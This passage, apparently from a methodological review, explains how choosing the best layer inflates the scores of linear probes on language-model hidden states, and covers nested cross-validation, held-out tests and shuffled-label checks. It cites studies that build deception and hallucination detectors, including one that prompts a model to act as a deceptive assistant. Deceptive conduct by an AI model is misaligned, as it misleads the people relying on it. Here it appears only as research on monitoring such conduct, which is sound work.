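which is 97% for five candidates and practically 100% for 32. Layers are not independent, of course. If every pair of the 32 scores has a correlation of 0.9, the chance is about 75%.

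Varma and Simon also measured the size of the error, using simulated gene data with no signal. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 in each class, and each sample had 6,000 random numbers with the same distribution in both classes. The true error rate of any classifier was therefore 50%. They generated at least 1,000 such datasets and tuned two kinds of classifier:

- Shrunken centroids, a relative of the mass-mean probe, assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average after pulling both averages towards the overall one. Varma and Simon used ten-fold cross-validation to choose how strongly to pull.
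- A support vector machine looks for a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between the classes. This one had two settings, which they chose by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single sample.

The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. On 20,000 fresh samples, both had an error of 50%. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the cross-validated estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

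The 12.2-point bias for shrunken centroids is striking because only one setting was tuned. Accuracy measured on 40 independent items has a standard error of 7.9 points when true accuracy is 50%, so the bias is about 1.5 standard errors, as expected from picking the best of ten independent candidates. A sweep of 32 correlated layers on 40 statements could easily produce as large a bias.

With more data and a real signal, the bias is much smaller. Cawley and Talbot compared two ways of evaluating a classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. In one, they tuned its two settings once on all the data and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. In the other, they tuned the settings afresh inside each fold, without the part left out for scoring. Here are the error rates, in per cent, for six of the datasets (the sizes are those of the benchmarks' standard training sets):

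| Dataset | Training examples | Settings chosen outside the folds | Settings chosen inside the folds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 200 | 26.28 | 27.47 | 1.19 |
| Thyroid | 140 | 3.74 | 4.28 | 0.54 |
| Titanic | 150 | 22.17 | 22.49 | 0.32 |
| Heart | 170 | 16.34 | 16.57 | 0.24 |
| German | 700 | 24.00 | 24.22 | 0.22 |
| Twonorm | 400 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 0.02 |

Choosing outside the folds gave the lower measured error on all 13 datasets, and on 11 of them the gap was more than twice its standard error. The median gap was only 0.2 points. As expected, the three largest gaps came from three of the four smallest training sets. Even half a point can matter when errors are rare. On the thyroid data, for example, choosing outside the folds made the error rate look about one-eighth lower. Cawley and Talbot note that many of the gaps are about as large as the typical difference between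 competing algorithms, so researchers who choose outside the folds could rank their own classifier first for that reason alone.

### Searching harder can make the choice worse

Selection can also damage the classifier itself. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 datasets of 64 samples each from a known distribution, so they could compute the true error of any classifier. They adjusted three settings step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validated error. On average, that error fell throughout the search. The true error also fell at first, but it began to rise slowly after 30 to 40 steps, because further steps were fitting the settings to chance patterns in the 64 samples.

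They found the same thing on the benchmark datasets when they compared a classifier that uses one scale for all its inputs with a version that uses a separate scale for each input. The second version can reproduce the first by making all the scales equal, so its best possible performance is at least as good. On the heart data, however, its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simpler version, even though its cross-validated error was lower.

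Both results are cases of selection loss. Sweeping over 32 layers is a far smaller search than tuning a dozen continuous settings, so the loss is probably mild when the layer is the only choice. It could grow when the same validation data are also used to make several other choices.

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias by using one loop to choose the layer and another to score the choice. For the 1,000 city statements it works like this:

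1. Divide all 1,000 statements at random into five outer folds of 200, each half true and half false. Keep related statements in the same fold.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the other 800 statements into five inner folds of 160.
3. At each of the 32 layers, train a probe on four inner folds and score it on the fifth. Rotate until each inner fold has been the one left out, and average the five scores.
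4. Pick the layer with the highest average, and train a new probe at that layer on all 800 statements.
5. Score this probe once on the outer fold set aside in step 2.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other outer folds, and average the five outer scores.

The inner loop requires 32 × 5 × 5 = 800 fits and step 4 adds 5 refits, compared with 160 fits for flat cross-validation. Each outer fold serves as the test set in turn, so there is no separate test set.

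Write $V_\ell^{(k)}$ for the score of layer $\ell$ on fold $k$, and $\hat\ell_k$ for the layer picked without fold $k$. The two versions then report

$$\text{flat}=\max_\ell\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}V_\ell^{(k)},\qquad \text{nested}=\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}V_{\hat\ell_k}^{(k)}.$$

The flat version uses the same statements to choose the layer and to score it, whereas the nested version chooses $\hat\ell_k$ and trains the probe without using the statements in fold $k$. Chance therefore affects the chosen layer's score on that fold just as it would affect the score of a layer named in advance, so the score is right on average for that probe.

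This works only if every choice that depends on the labels happens inside the loop. If a researcher uses all 1,000 statements to pick the token position and then nests only the choice of layer, the statements in the outer folds have already influenced the choice of position. Varma and Simon attribute near-zero errors on gene data with no signal to selecting the genes outside the loop. Those data are like the case with scrambled labels described earlier.

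When Varma and Simon applied nested cross-validation to shrunken centroids, again on data with no signal, the estimated error averaged 54.2%, compared with a true error of 50.0%. They tested the support vector machine on data with a real signal, where 10 of the 6,000 numbers differed between the classes, and the estimated error averaged 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%. Nested cross-validation removed the optimism, but both estimates were a few points too pessimistic.

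Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't fully explain the result on data with no signal, where the true error is 50% for a training set of any size. A more likely cause is that leaving out one sample makes the classes unequal. The left-out sample's class then has 19 training examples while the other has 20, which biases the classifier slightly against the correct label. Outer folds with equal numbers of true and false statements avoid this problem.

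### Which layer the score belongs to

The layer picked in step 4 can differ from one outer fold to the next. The five picks might be layers 14, 15, 14, 17 and 13, for example. The nested score therefore estimates how well the whole procedure of sweeping the layers, choosing one and refitting works, not how well any one layer does. If the picks all lie on a plateau, the differences between them hardly matter. If they were scattered from layer 6 to layer 28, that would be a sign that we can't tell from the data which layer is best, although the nested score would still be a fair estimate for the procedure.

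To get a final probe, the researcher runs the same procedure once more on all the data. In the example, that means an ordinary five-fold sweep over the 1,000 statements (another 160 fits), followed by one refit at the winning layer. The researcher still reports the earlier nested score, not the winning score of this last sweep.

Rescoring the most frequently chosen layer on the same five outer folds and reporting the result would be a mistake. Cawley and Talbot tested a similar shortcut that was common at the time. Researchers tuned their settings on the first five of a benchmark's 100 train-test splits, took the median of each setting, and used those medians on all 100 splits. On the heart data, this gave an error of 15.7%, while tuning afresh on every split gave 16.7%. The shortcut's error was lower partly because some of the test examples had been used for tuning. The bias also appeared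 in simulated data with no such overlap, because the median of five choices is steadier than the single choice that a user of the method would make.

### Nested selection in recent probing work

Two studies from 2026 use nested selection for probes, though neither is about truthfulness. In *READER*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) try to identify which of 100 language models wrote a given response. They run the response through a separate, fixed model and use a linear probe on that model's hidden states to predict the source. Their data are 50,000 responses, one from each of the 100 models to each of 500 prompts.

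They divide the prompts into five folds, keeping all 100 responses to a prompt together. When one fold is the outer fold, the other four are the inner folds. At every layer, they train a probe on three inner folds and measure its accuracy on the fourth, rotating through all four. They then choose the layer with the highest average accuracy, refit its probe on all 40,000 responses in the inner folds, and score it once on the 10,000 in the outer fold. With the best of their four main reading models, the probe identified the correct source from a single response 50.4% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

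Reusing the outer folds as inner folds can also reduce computation. A probe trained on folds 1, 2 and 3 can be scored on fold 4 when fold 5 is held out as the outer fold, and on fold 5 when fold 4 is held out. With five folds and 32 layers, this cuts the number of inner fits from 640 to 320.

For some later analyses, Liu and colleagues needed a single layer per reading model, so they used the one chosen most often across the five outer folds. They applied it to a different task with its own labels, where the earlier choice could not inflate the score. With so much data, selection would have added little bias anyway. For a 32-layer model and 40,000 independent responses, the logarithm formula gives an upper limit on the bias of about 0.7 points. The true limit is higher because responses to the same prompt are not independent.

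In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) use the inner loop to choose a penalty instead of a layer. They let a model reason step by step, copy one of its hidden states into a second run where the model must answer immediately, and record whether the answer is correct. The probe predicts this outcome from the copied state. For each of 25 tasks, they split the questions into five folds, which keeps states from the same chain of reasoning together. In each outer fold, they compare eight penalties, from 0.0001 to 1,000, by cross-validation on the other four folds, then refit the probe with the best one. The average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

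They did not nest the choice of layer, but it can have had very little effect on their results, because they saved hidden states at only three late layers and reported the middle one, which was within 0.003 AUROC of the best in both models. They also trained a second set of probes on all the questions of a task, choosing the penalty by flat cross-validation. They say this selection is not nested, but it didn't need to be, since they scored those probes only on other tasks.

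### Cost, lost data and noise

The usual complaint about nested cross-validation is that it takes too much computation. Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix (2011), in *Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate*, warn that it can become intractable, especially if the inner classifiers need their own tuning loop. This is rarely a serious problem for linear probes, because all the fits use the same saved hidden states. Liu and colleagues report that, once they had saved the inputs for every layer, the complete inner search and refit took 0.35 to 0.64 seconds per outer fold on one H200 graphics processor. Retraining a large part of the language model for every candidate would take far more computation.

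Losing training data is a more serious objection. With five outer and five inner folds, each inner probe trains on 64% of the labelled statements. If there are only 100 statements, the layer that does best with 64 training statements may not be the one that does best with all 100. Using more folds leaves more statements for training but requires more fits.

The nested estimate is also noisy. Bernau and colleagues point out that it sometimes falls outside the range of the candidates' own cross-validated scores, which looks absurd. For example, suppose there are two layers and two folds. Layer A scores 60% on the first fold and 50% on the second, and layer B does the reverse, so both average 55%. A researcher who chooses on the first fold picks A, which scores 50% on the second. If they choose on the second fold, they pick B, which scores 50% on the first. The nested estimate is therefore 50%,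 lower than either layer's average. (For simplicity, the example uses the same probes for choosing and scoring.) Such errors balance out over many datasets, but a researcher usually has only one dataset.

In small samples, then, the nested score may not be much closer to the truth than the flat one. In the earlier example of ten equally good layers, flat selection adds a bias of about 3 points, and the flat score's typical total error, including noise, is about 5 points. A nested score would have no selection bias, but its noise alone would be at least 4.3 points. The stronger reason to nest is that noise tends to cancel out across many studies and selection bias does not. The average of 50 flat scores from 50 papers would be precise but still about 3 points too high.

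### Correcting the winning score without new fits

Some methods estimate the bias from the fold scores that a flat sweep has already produced. Bernau and colleagues describe one that Tibshirani and Tibshirani proposed in 2009. It compares the overall winner, $\hat\ell$, with the layer that happened to do best on each single fold:

$$\text{correction}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\max_\ell V_\ell^{(k)}-V_{\hat\ell}^{(k)}\Big).$$

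The researcher subtracts this gap from the winning score. The reasoning is that the best layer on one fold beats the overall winner there largely by luck, so the gap gives an idea of how much selection can raise a score by luck.

However, a single fold is much noisier than the whole dataset, so the correction is often too large. If all the layers are equally good, the winner's average score is too high by some bias, and the best score on a fold with $1/K$ of the data is too high by $\sqrt K$ times that bias. The expected correction is the difference, which is $\sqrt K-1$ times the bias, or 1.24 times for five folds and 2.16 times for ten. With 32 independent layers, no signal and 100 statements, the winning score averages about 60%, but the corrected score would average about 48% with five folds and less than 40% with ten.

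Guan adapts the split-half method to cross-validation, adjusting for the smaller folds. For each fold, one picks the layer that scores best on it and measures how far that layer's score drops on the other folds. The correction is the average drop divided by $\sqrt K$. In the same example with five folds, the drop averages about 23 points and the correction is about 10, which is right. Bernau and colleagues instead average the scores of all the candidates, weighting each candidate by its estimated probability of coming first, so their result always stays within the range of the candidates' scores.

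These corrections are useful when nested cross-validation takes too much compute, or when someone wants to check a published sweep and has only the fold scores. They require more assumptions than nesting does. For example, Guan's division by $\sqrt K$ is less accurate if the layers' true scores decline gradually from the best.

### What a cross-validated score estimates

Even without selection bias, the score does not measure the final probe's own error. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) distinguish the error of the model fitted to a particular dataset from the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same size. They prove that for ordinary least-squares regression, under standard assumptions, cross-validation estimates the average error better than it estimates the error of the particular model. The cross-validated error is very little help in judging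 whether a particular training set produced an unusually good or bad model.

The average is the more useful quantity for comparing probing methods, but someone about to deploy one probe as a lie detector would rather know that probe's own accuracy. Suppose probes trained on different samples of 800 statements range in true accuracy from 72% to 78%. A cross-validated score near 75% describes the typical probe, but the accuracy of the deployed probe could be anywhere in that range.

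The usual confidence interval around a cross-validated score is too narrow. Researchers compute it as if the errors on individual items were independent, but the errors are correlated because each item is used for training in some folds and for testing in another. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which carried any signal, and fitted logistic regression with a fixed penalty. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to be correct. Nested selection would not have helped, because the example involved no selection. Researchers often train probes in similar conditions, with 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a few hundred labelled statements.

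Bates and colleagues propose a remedy that they also call nested cross-validation. Their extra loop estimates how variable the cross-validated error is, so that the interval can be wide enough. It does not choose a layer or any other setting. "Nested cross-validation" in a paper may therefore refer to either procedure, and readers need to know what the inner loop did to tell whether the reported score is free of selection bias.

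A large enough held-out test set avoids both difficulties. It measures the accuracy of the finished probe itself, as long as nobody refits the probe afterwards. If the test statements are independent, the ordinary confidence interval is valid, because none of them was used to train or choose the probe. With 200 test statements and an accuracy of 75%, that interval runs from about 69% to 81%.

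## What a held-out test must be kept apart from

A held-out test gives an unbiased score for the chosen probe, no matter how many layers the researcher searched, as long as the test statements played no part in producing that probe. Write $D$ for everything that went into the probe, such as the training statements, the validation statements and the random seeds, and write $T_\ell$ for the test score of the probe at layer $\ell$. Once $D$ is fixed, so are the chosen layer $\hat\ell$ and its weights. If the test statements are fresh draws, independent of $D$, then

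$$E\big[T_{\hat\ell}\mid D\big]=s_{\hat\ell}.$$

*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) gives the same equation for error rates. The equation doesn't include the number of layers. With 100 validation statements and 32 layers that carry no signal, the selected layer's validation accuracy averages about 60%, but its test accuracy averages 50%. Searching 32,000 layers wouldn't change the test average.

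"Unbiased" means right on average over all the test sets the researcher might have drawn, including those with disappointing results. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 75%, the test set has 100 statements, and the researcher writes up the result only if the test accuracy is at least 75%. The published figure averages about 78.5%, even though nobody misused the test set.

### Choosing again after the test

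The simplest way to spoil a test set is to score all 32 layers on it and report the highest score. The layer with that score is the oracle layer, and its score is biased in the same way as the best validation score, because the test set was used to choose the layer. Plotting every layer's test score is fine, provided that the main reported score belongs to the layer chosen beforehand.

A less obvious version happens one step at a time. A researcher tests the layer-14 probe on 200 statements and gets 72%. They switch from the last token to an average over all tokens, test again on the same statements, get 76%, and report that. If both probes have a true accuracy of 75% and their test scores have a correlation of 0.5, keeping the better score adds about 1.2 points to the reported accuracy on average. Keeping the best of ten such scores adds about 3.3 points.

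Borrowing a layer from an earlier paper can have the same effect. If that paper chose layer 14 using all 1,000 city statements, a new researcher who holds out 200 of them does not have a fresh test of a layer-14 probe, even if the researcher has never looked at those 200.

### Using one test set many times

So far, the damage is no worse than what comes from selecting among a list of candidates. It can be worse if test results influence what the researcher builds next.

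Suppose again that 32 layers carry no signal and that their probes guess independently. The test set has 200 statements. Someone who picks the layer with the best test accuracy will report about 57%. Someone else uses the 32 test accuracies to reverse the output of every probe below 50%, then takes a majority vote. After the reversals, the probes average 2.8 points above chance on these statements, and voting combines their small advantages. The vote scores about 62% on the test set but 50% on new statements.

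The vote's excess of 12 points is larger than the roughly 9 points that the logarithm formula allows for the best of 32 candidates on 200 statements. The formula assumes that the candidates existed before anyone saw a test score, but the researcher used the test set to choose this vote from $2^{32}$ possible votes, since each probe can be reversed or not. With 200 signal-free probes instead of 32, the vote would score about 79%.

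Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) study this problem, which they call adaptive data analysis, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. In one argument, they count possibilities as above. A researcher who has received $k$ bits of information from the data might run any of up to $2^k$ analyses next, and all of them count as candidates. *The Generic Holdout* gives general rates for how many questions a dataset of $n$ items can support. The number may be exponential in $n$ if the researcher fixes the questions in advance, but only proportional to $n$ if each question can depend on the earlier answers.

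Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, limits what a researcher learns from the held-out data. The researcher submits a classifier, and the algorithm compares its score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they are close. Otherwise the researcher gets a figure with random noise added. The researcher can then test exponentially many classifiers on the same held-out set, as long as the number that overfit is at most of the order of $n^2$.

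This would not help much with linear probes if applied literally. They usually score close to 100% on their training data, so nearly every comparison would show a gap and use up part of the allowance. Comparing the validation score with the held-out score would make more sense, because the two should be close for most probes. Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy is at least 70%. For a single layer sweep, though, scoring one probe once is much easier.

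Public benchmarks are harder to protect because hundreds of people may have tuned their methods on the same questions, and a newcomer who copies the most successful method inherits those choices. Dwork and colleagues mention the ImageNet image-recognition competition as an example of such reuse. The only complete protection is to test the probe on statements written after it was finished.

### Preprocessing fitted on all the data

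Researchers often rescale hidden states before training a probe, so that each of the 4,096 numbers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they compute the means and standard deviations from all 1,000 statements, the test statements have some influence on the probe.

Moscovich and Rosset distinguish preprocessing that uses the labels from preprocessing that doesn't. Using the labels of the whole dataset usually makes the score too high, as in the earlier case of choosing genes outside the loop. They show that label-free steps can also bias the score, in either direction, because every test item helped to determine the transformation and a new item will not have done so. Many statisticians consider these steps harmless, and a leading textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, recommends them as safe. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 articles that used cross-validated prediction in a year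 and a half of *Science*, and seven of them had preprocessed the full dataset first.

The bias from plain rescaling is probably negligible, since each of 1,000 statements contributes only a thousandth of the mean. The bias is more worrying when a few hundred statements determine many directions at once, as in principal component analysis, which compresses the hidden states to the directions along which they vary most. Moscovich and Rosset cite a study of gene data in which running principal component analysis on the whole dataset made cross-validated scores too optimistic.

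The risk is easy to avoid. The researcher learns the transformation from the training statements alone and applies it unchanged to the validation and test statements. In cross-validation, the researcher must relearn it for every split.

### Keeping related statements together

A random split can also fail because the statements are not independent. Suppose the training set contains "Agadir is in Morocco" and the test set contains "Agadir is in Peru". Their hidden states will be similar because the statements share most of their words. A probe that has partly memorised its training data will tend to score both as true and so get the second wrong. This kind of leak makes the test score too *low*. If both statements are in the training set, the probe gains nothing by memorising the city, because the city appears once with a true label and once with a false one.

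Several answers to one question usually cause the opposite error, a test score that is too high. Say a researcher has a model answer 100 questions ten times each and labels every answer as right or wrong. The model will often get all ten answers to a question right or all ten wrong. After a random 80/20 split of the 1,000 answers, almost every test answer has other answers to the same question in the training set. A probe could then score very well by recognising the question and recalling its usual label, without any information about truth. If a question comes with a mixture of true and false answers, as in TruthfulQA, it's difficult to say in advance whether the score will be too high or too low.

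A grouped split prevents both errors by keeping all related items in the same set. The researcher assigns whole cities or questions to the training, validation or test set, and does the same for every inner and outer fold of a cross-validation. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* splits each model's 500 stories into 300 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, so that no story contributes events to two sets.

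How to group statements before splitting them depends on what will be new when someone uses the probe. If the probe will be used on cities absent from its training data, all the statements about a given city should go on the same side of the split. "Peru" will still occur on both sides, which is fine if the statements it is later used on also mention countries from the training data.

Grouping removes the bias but does not make the test items independent of one another. If each question has $m$ answers, and whether the probe gets one right has correlation $\rho$ with whether it gets another to the same question right, then $n$ answers are worth only about

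$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten answers per question and $\rho=0.5$, 1,000 test answers are worth about 180. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole groups, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* does with its stories.

### Two recent studies that keep the test apart

Bajwa and Poesio follow most of these rules. For their deception probes, they presented each of 306 true facts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once after telling it that it was an honest assistant and once after telling it that it was a deceptive one. They cut off the last five words of each fact, so that the model could still have finished it truthfully or falsely, and the probes read only the remaining words. Because those words are the same in both versions, a probe can't succeed by recognising vocabulary.

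They set aside a fifth of the facts for testing. On the remaining facts they ran five-fold cross-validation at all 32 layers, keeping the two versions of a fact in the same fold. Each layer's score was the AUROC of a mass-mean probe on hidden states averaged over the fact's tokens. The score was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. Their rule for ties was to take the earliest layer, so they chose layer 12.

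Then they trained five probes at that layer and scored them on the facts set aside and on two datasets from other sources. In AI Liar, which has 54 examples, the model's answer is again the same in both versions and only the situation described beforehand makes it deceptive. In Roleplaying, which has 742, the honest and deceptive answers have different wording. The AUROCs were:

| Probe at layer 12 | Facts set aside | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
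|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Mass-mean, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic regression, learned weighting of tokens | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

Since no example in these columns helped to choose the layer, the search over 32 layers cannot have inflated any of the scores. The results also give a rough idea of how much it inflated the selection score. Bajwa and Poesio chose layers for high-stakes situations and sycophancy in the same way, so one can compare the winning cross-validated AUROC with the same type of probe's AUROC on the examples set aside:

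| Behaviour | Layer chosen | Winning cross-validated score | Score on examples set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 0.928 |

The differences are in both directions and about as large as the noise, so selection bias was evidently small here. The fall to 0.55–0.71 on Roleplaying has to do with the different kind of data, and selection bias can't explain it.

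The comparison between probes still involves a little selection. Logistic regression over all tokens has the highest Roleplaying score, 0.706, but it is the best of five probes on the same data used to score them. Its 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.74, which implies a standard error of about 0.02. If the five probes were equally good and independent, the top score would be about 0.02 too high. Bajwa and Poesio also note that choosing the layer with a mass-mean probe slightly favours the mass-mean probes, so the logistic regression probes may score lower than they would at a layer chosen for them.

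In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to measure whether a model's support for a claim persists when the claim is considered alongside others. Their probes sort statements into true, false and neither, and the third class contains statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. They split the statements roughly 55/20/25 into training, calibration and test sets, keeping all statements about the same entity in one set. They computed the rescaling of the hidden states from the training set only.

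Dies and colleagues used the same calibration statements to convert the probe's raw scores into probabilities and to pick the layer where those probabilities fitted the labels best. They did this separately for each of 12 models and three subjects, 36 sweeps in all. Because the statements were used twice, they rightly describe the winning score as a diagnostic for choosing a layer and not as an independent estimate of how well the probabilities fit new statements. The distortion is presumably slight, since the conversion involves only about a dozen fitted numbers and at least 1,300 statements. All their later analyses use the test statements, which had no role in fitting, calibration or the choice of layer.

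### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

Sometimes a researcher has no untouched data left and wants to know whether a winning validation score could be luck. A shuffled-label test can answer that, provided that it repeats the whole search:

1. Run the sweep with the real labels and record the winning layer's score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the statements, leaving the hidden states as they are. Any link between the two is now accidental.
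3. Refit the probes at all 32 layers with the shuffled labels, choose the best layer by the same rule as before, and record its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, with a new shuffle each time.

The p-value is then

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}}.$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this formula and explains that adding 1 to the numerator and denominator guarantees that a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, however few shuffles there are. The smallest possible $p$ is about 0.048 with 20 shuffles and about 0.0099 with 100. A hundred shuffles of a five-fold sweep over 32 layers need 16,000 fits, which is practical for linear probes on saved hidden states.

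Shuffling only at the winning layer does not account for the search across layers. In the earlier example, the best of 32 signal-free layers scored about 60% by luck. If the researcher shuffles only at that layer, few of the shuffled scores reach 60%, so the result looks significant. If the researcher repeats the sweep for each shuffle, most of the winning scores reach 60%, and $p$ is about 0.6.

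Repeating the sweep also accounts for the correlation between layers. Each shuffle gives all 32 layers the same false labels, so chance effects are correlated across neighbouring layers, as they are with the real labels, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate the correlation. The single-layer test is appropriate if the researcher named the layer in advance, or if the score comes from a test set that wasn't used to choose the layer.

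The shuffles must also preserve the group structure of the data. With true-false pairs, the researcher tosses a coin for each pair and swaps its two labels on heads. If all the answers to a question share a label, the researcher shuffles labels between questions, not between individual answers. Otherwise the shuffled data lack the structure of the real data, and the comparison is unfair.

A small p-value shows only that the hidden states are related to the labels. It doesn't estimate the probe's accuracy. Subtracting the average excess over chance with shuffled labels from the real score would usually overcorrect for selection bias, because that bias tends to be largest when no layer has any signal.

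### Untrained networks and control tasks

A real relation between hidden states and labels may have little to do with anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they hadn't corrected for how many places they had looked. The paper reports a comparable check on BERT, an older language model from Google. With all of BERT's weights set at random, a simple probe could still predict to some extent whether a film review was positive or negative.

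A larger version of the experiment used probes trained on 1,000 sentences at every layer of the real BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than guessing. The later layers were beginning to score higher than the random copies, but the difference was not statistically significant at any layer. A network with random weights still gives different words different vectors, so its average hidden state carries information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" are often enough to predict the review's sentiment. A shuffled-label test would probably have shown a clear signal in the random copies too, because the words do predict sentiment.

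The comparison came out differently on other tasks. The middle layers of BERT beat the random copies at identifying parts of speech. At predicting the latitude and longitude of places, the later layers of the small model Pythia-160m clearly beat those of copies that kept the original word vectors but had random layers above them. Truth probes seem less prone to this problem if the dataset is well balanced. Bao and colleagues' probes did little better than chance on a model with random weights. A researcher who reports only the best layer of the trained model should compare it with the best layer of each random copy, for the same reason that a shuffled-label test must repeat the sweep.

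Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these labels in new text only by remembering them from training, word by word. They subtract the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. If selectivity is small, the probe might be doing well on the real task by memorising words too.

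A control task for the city statements would give each city a random label and use it for every statement about that city. A probe could score well above 50% on this task under a random split, but not if all statements about a city were on the same side of the split, because the training set would then contain no information about the labels of the test cities. The control task therefore measures how much a probe could memorise if related statements were on both sides of the split. Shuffled labels are used instead to test for luck in the search over layers.

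### What 300 labelled statements can buy

Keeping a test set apart is expensive when labels are scarce. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points around an accuracy of 75%, the number of independent test statements has to be

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.75\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx 288.$$

So about 290 statements are needed for the test alone, and a researcher with 300 would have ten left for training. (Plus or minus 3 points would take about 800.) Here are three more realistic ways to divide the 300, assuming that the statements are independent and the true accuracy is 75%:

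| Plan | Statements that train the scored probe | Statements that compare the layers | Statements that supply the final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, 180/60/60 | 180 | 60 | 60 | ±11 points |
| Five-fold sweep on 200, test on 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 | ±8.5 points |
| Nested cross-validation, five outer folds | 240 | 240 | 300, in turn | ±4.9 points or more |

The single split is the weakest plan. With sixty validation statements, each layer's score has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the choice of layer is quite noisy. The test interval of 64% to 86% would hardly distinguish a mediocre probe from a good one. Using cross-validation on 200 statements instead of a fixed validation set improves both the choice of layer and the final estimate.

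Nested cross-validation uses the labels most efficiently, but the ordinary formula makes its interval of plus or minus 4.9 points too narrow. Widening it by the factor of 1.6 from Bates and colleagues' example would give plus or minus 7.8 points, only slightly narrower than the interval from the plan with 100 test statements. The nested score also measures the performance of the procedure rather than that of a particular probe.

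Nesting is probably the better use of 300 labels when the goal is to compare probing methods or to test whether a model's hidden states carry any truthfulness signal. Someone who plans to deploy a single probe would do better to sweep the layers on 200, test the finished probe once on the other 100, and accept the wider interval. Labelling another 190 statements and adding them all to the test set before using it would narrow that interval to plus or minus 5 points.

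## How much the choice of layer matters in measured cases, and alternatives to the single best score

A layer sweep uses labels that a researcher could keep for the final test. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much better the best layer is than one picked without labels, such as the middle one. In a comparison across three models and three datasets, the best layer's AUROC was on average 0.011 higher than the middle layer's.

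### LayerMix: averaging five layers

The comparison comes from *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, in which Lee, Seo and Lim build detectors for hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements by a language model. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 4,135 items from TruthfulQA and on two dialogue datasets, FaithDial (5,848 items) and HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000). The models read true and false answers supplied with the datasets and did not generate their own. The probes were logistic regressions on the hidden state of the last token, with a strong penalty on large weights.

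Their method, LayerMix, averages several layers instead of relying on one:

1. At every layer, run five-fold cross-validation on the training data and record the probe's average AUROC.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest averages.
3. At each of these layers, train a new probe on all the training data.
4. For a new statement $x$, average the five probes' probabilities:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac15\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L^*}f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}(x)\big).$$

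Here $\mathcal L^*$ is the set of five layers, $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is that layer's probe. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the five layers were 17 to 21, and each scored above 0.93 on its own. Scoring all the layers took about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples, and training the five final probes took about 5 more seconds.

The AUROCs, averaged over the three models, were:

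| Rule | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer a quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| Random layer | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Layer three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Average of all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
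| Oracle layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

(The paper gives 0.918 as the mean for the last layer, but the three scores average 0.916.)

A random layer did about as well as the last one, so there is little reason here to follow the common practice of probing the last layer. The middle layer did well partly because it was close to the best one. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have 32 layers, and their best layers were between 12 and 16. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and its best layer was 18 on all three datasets.

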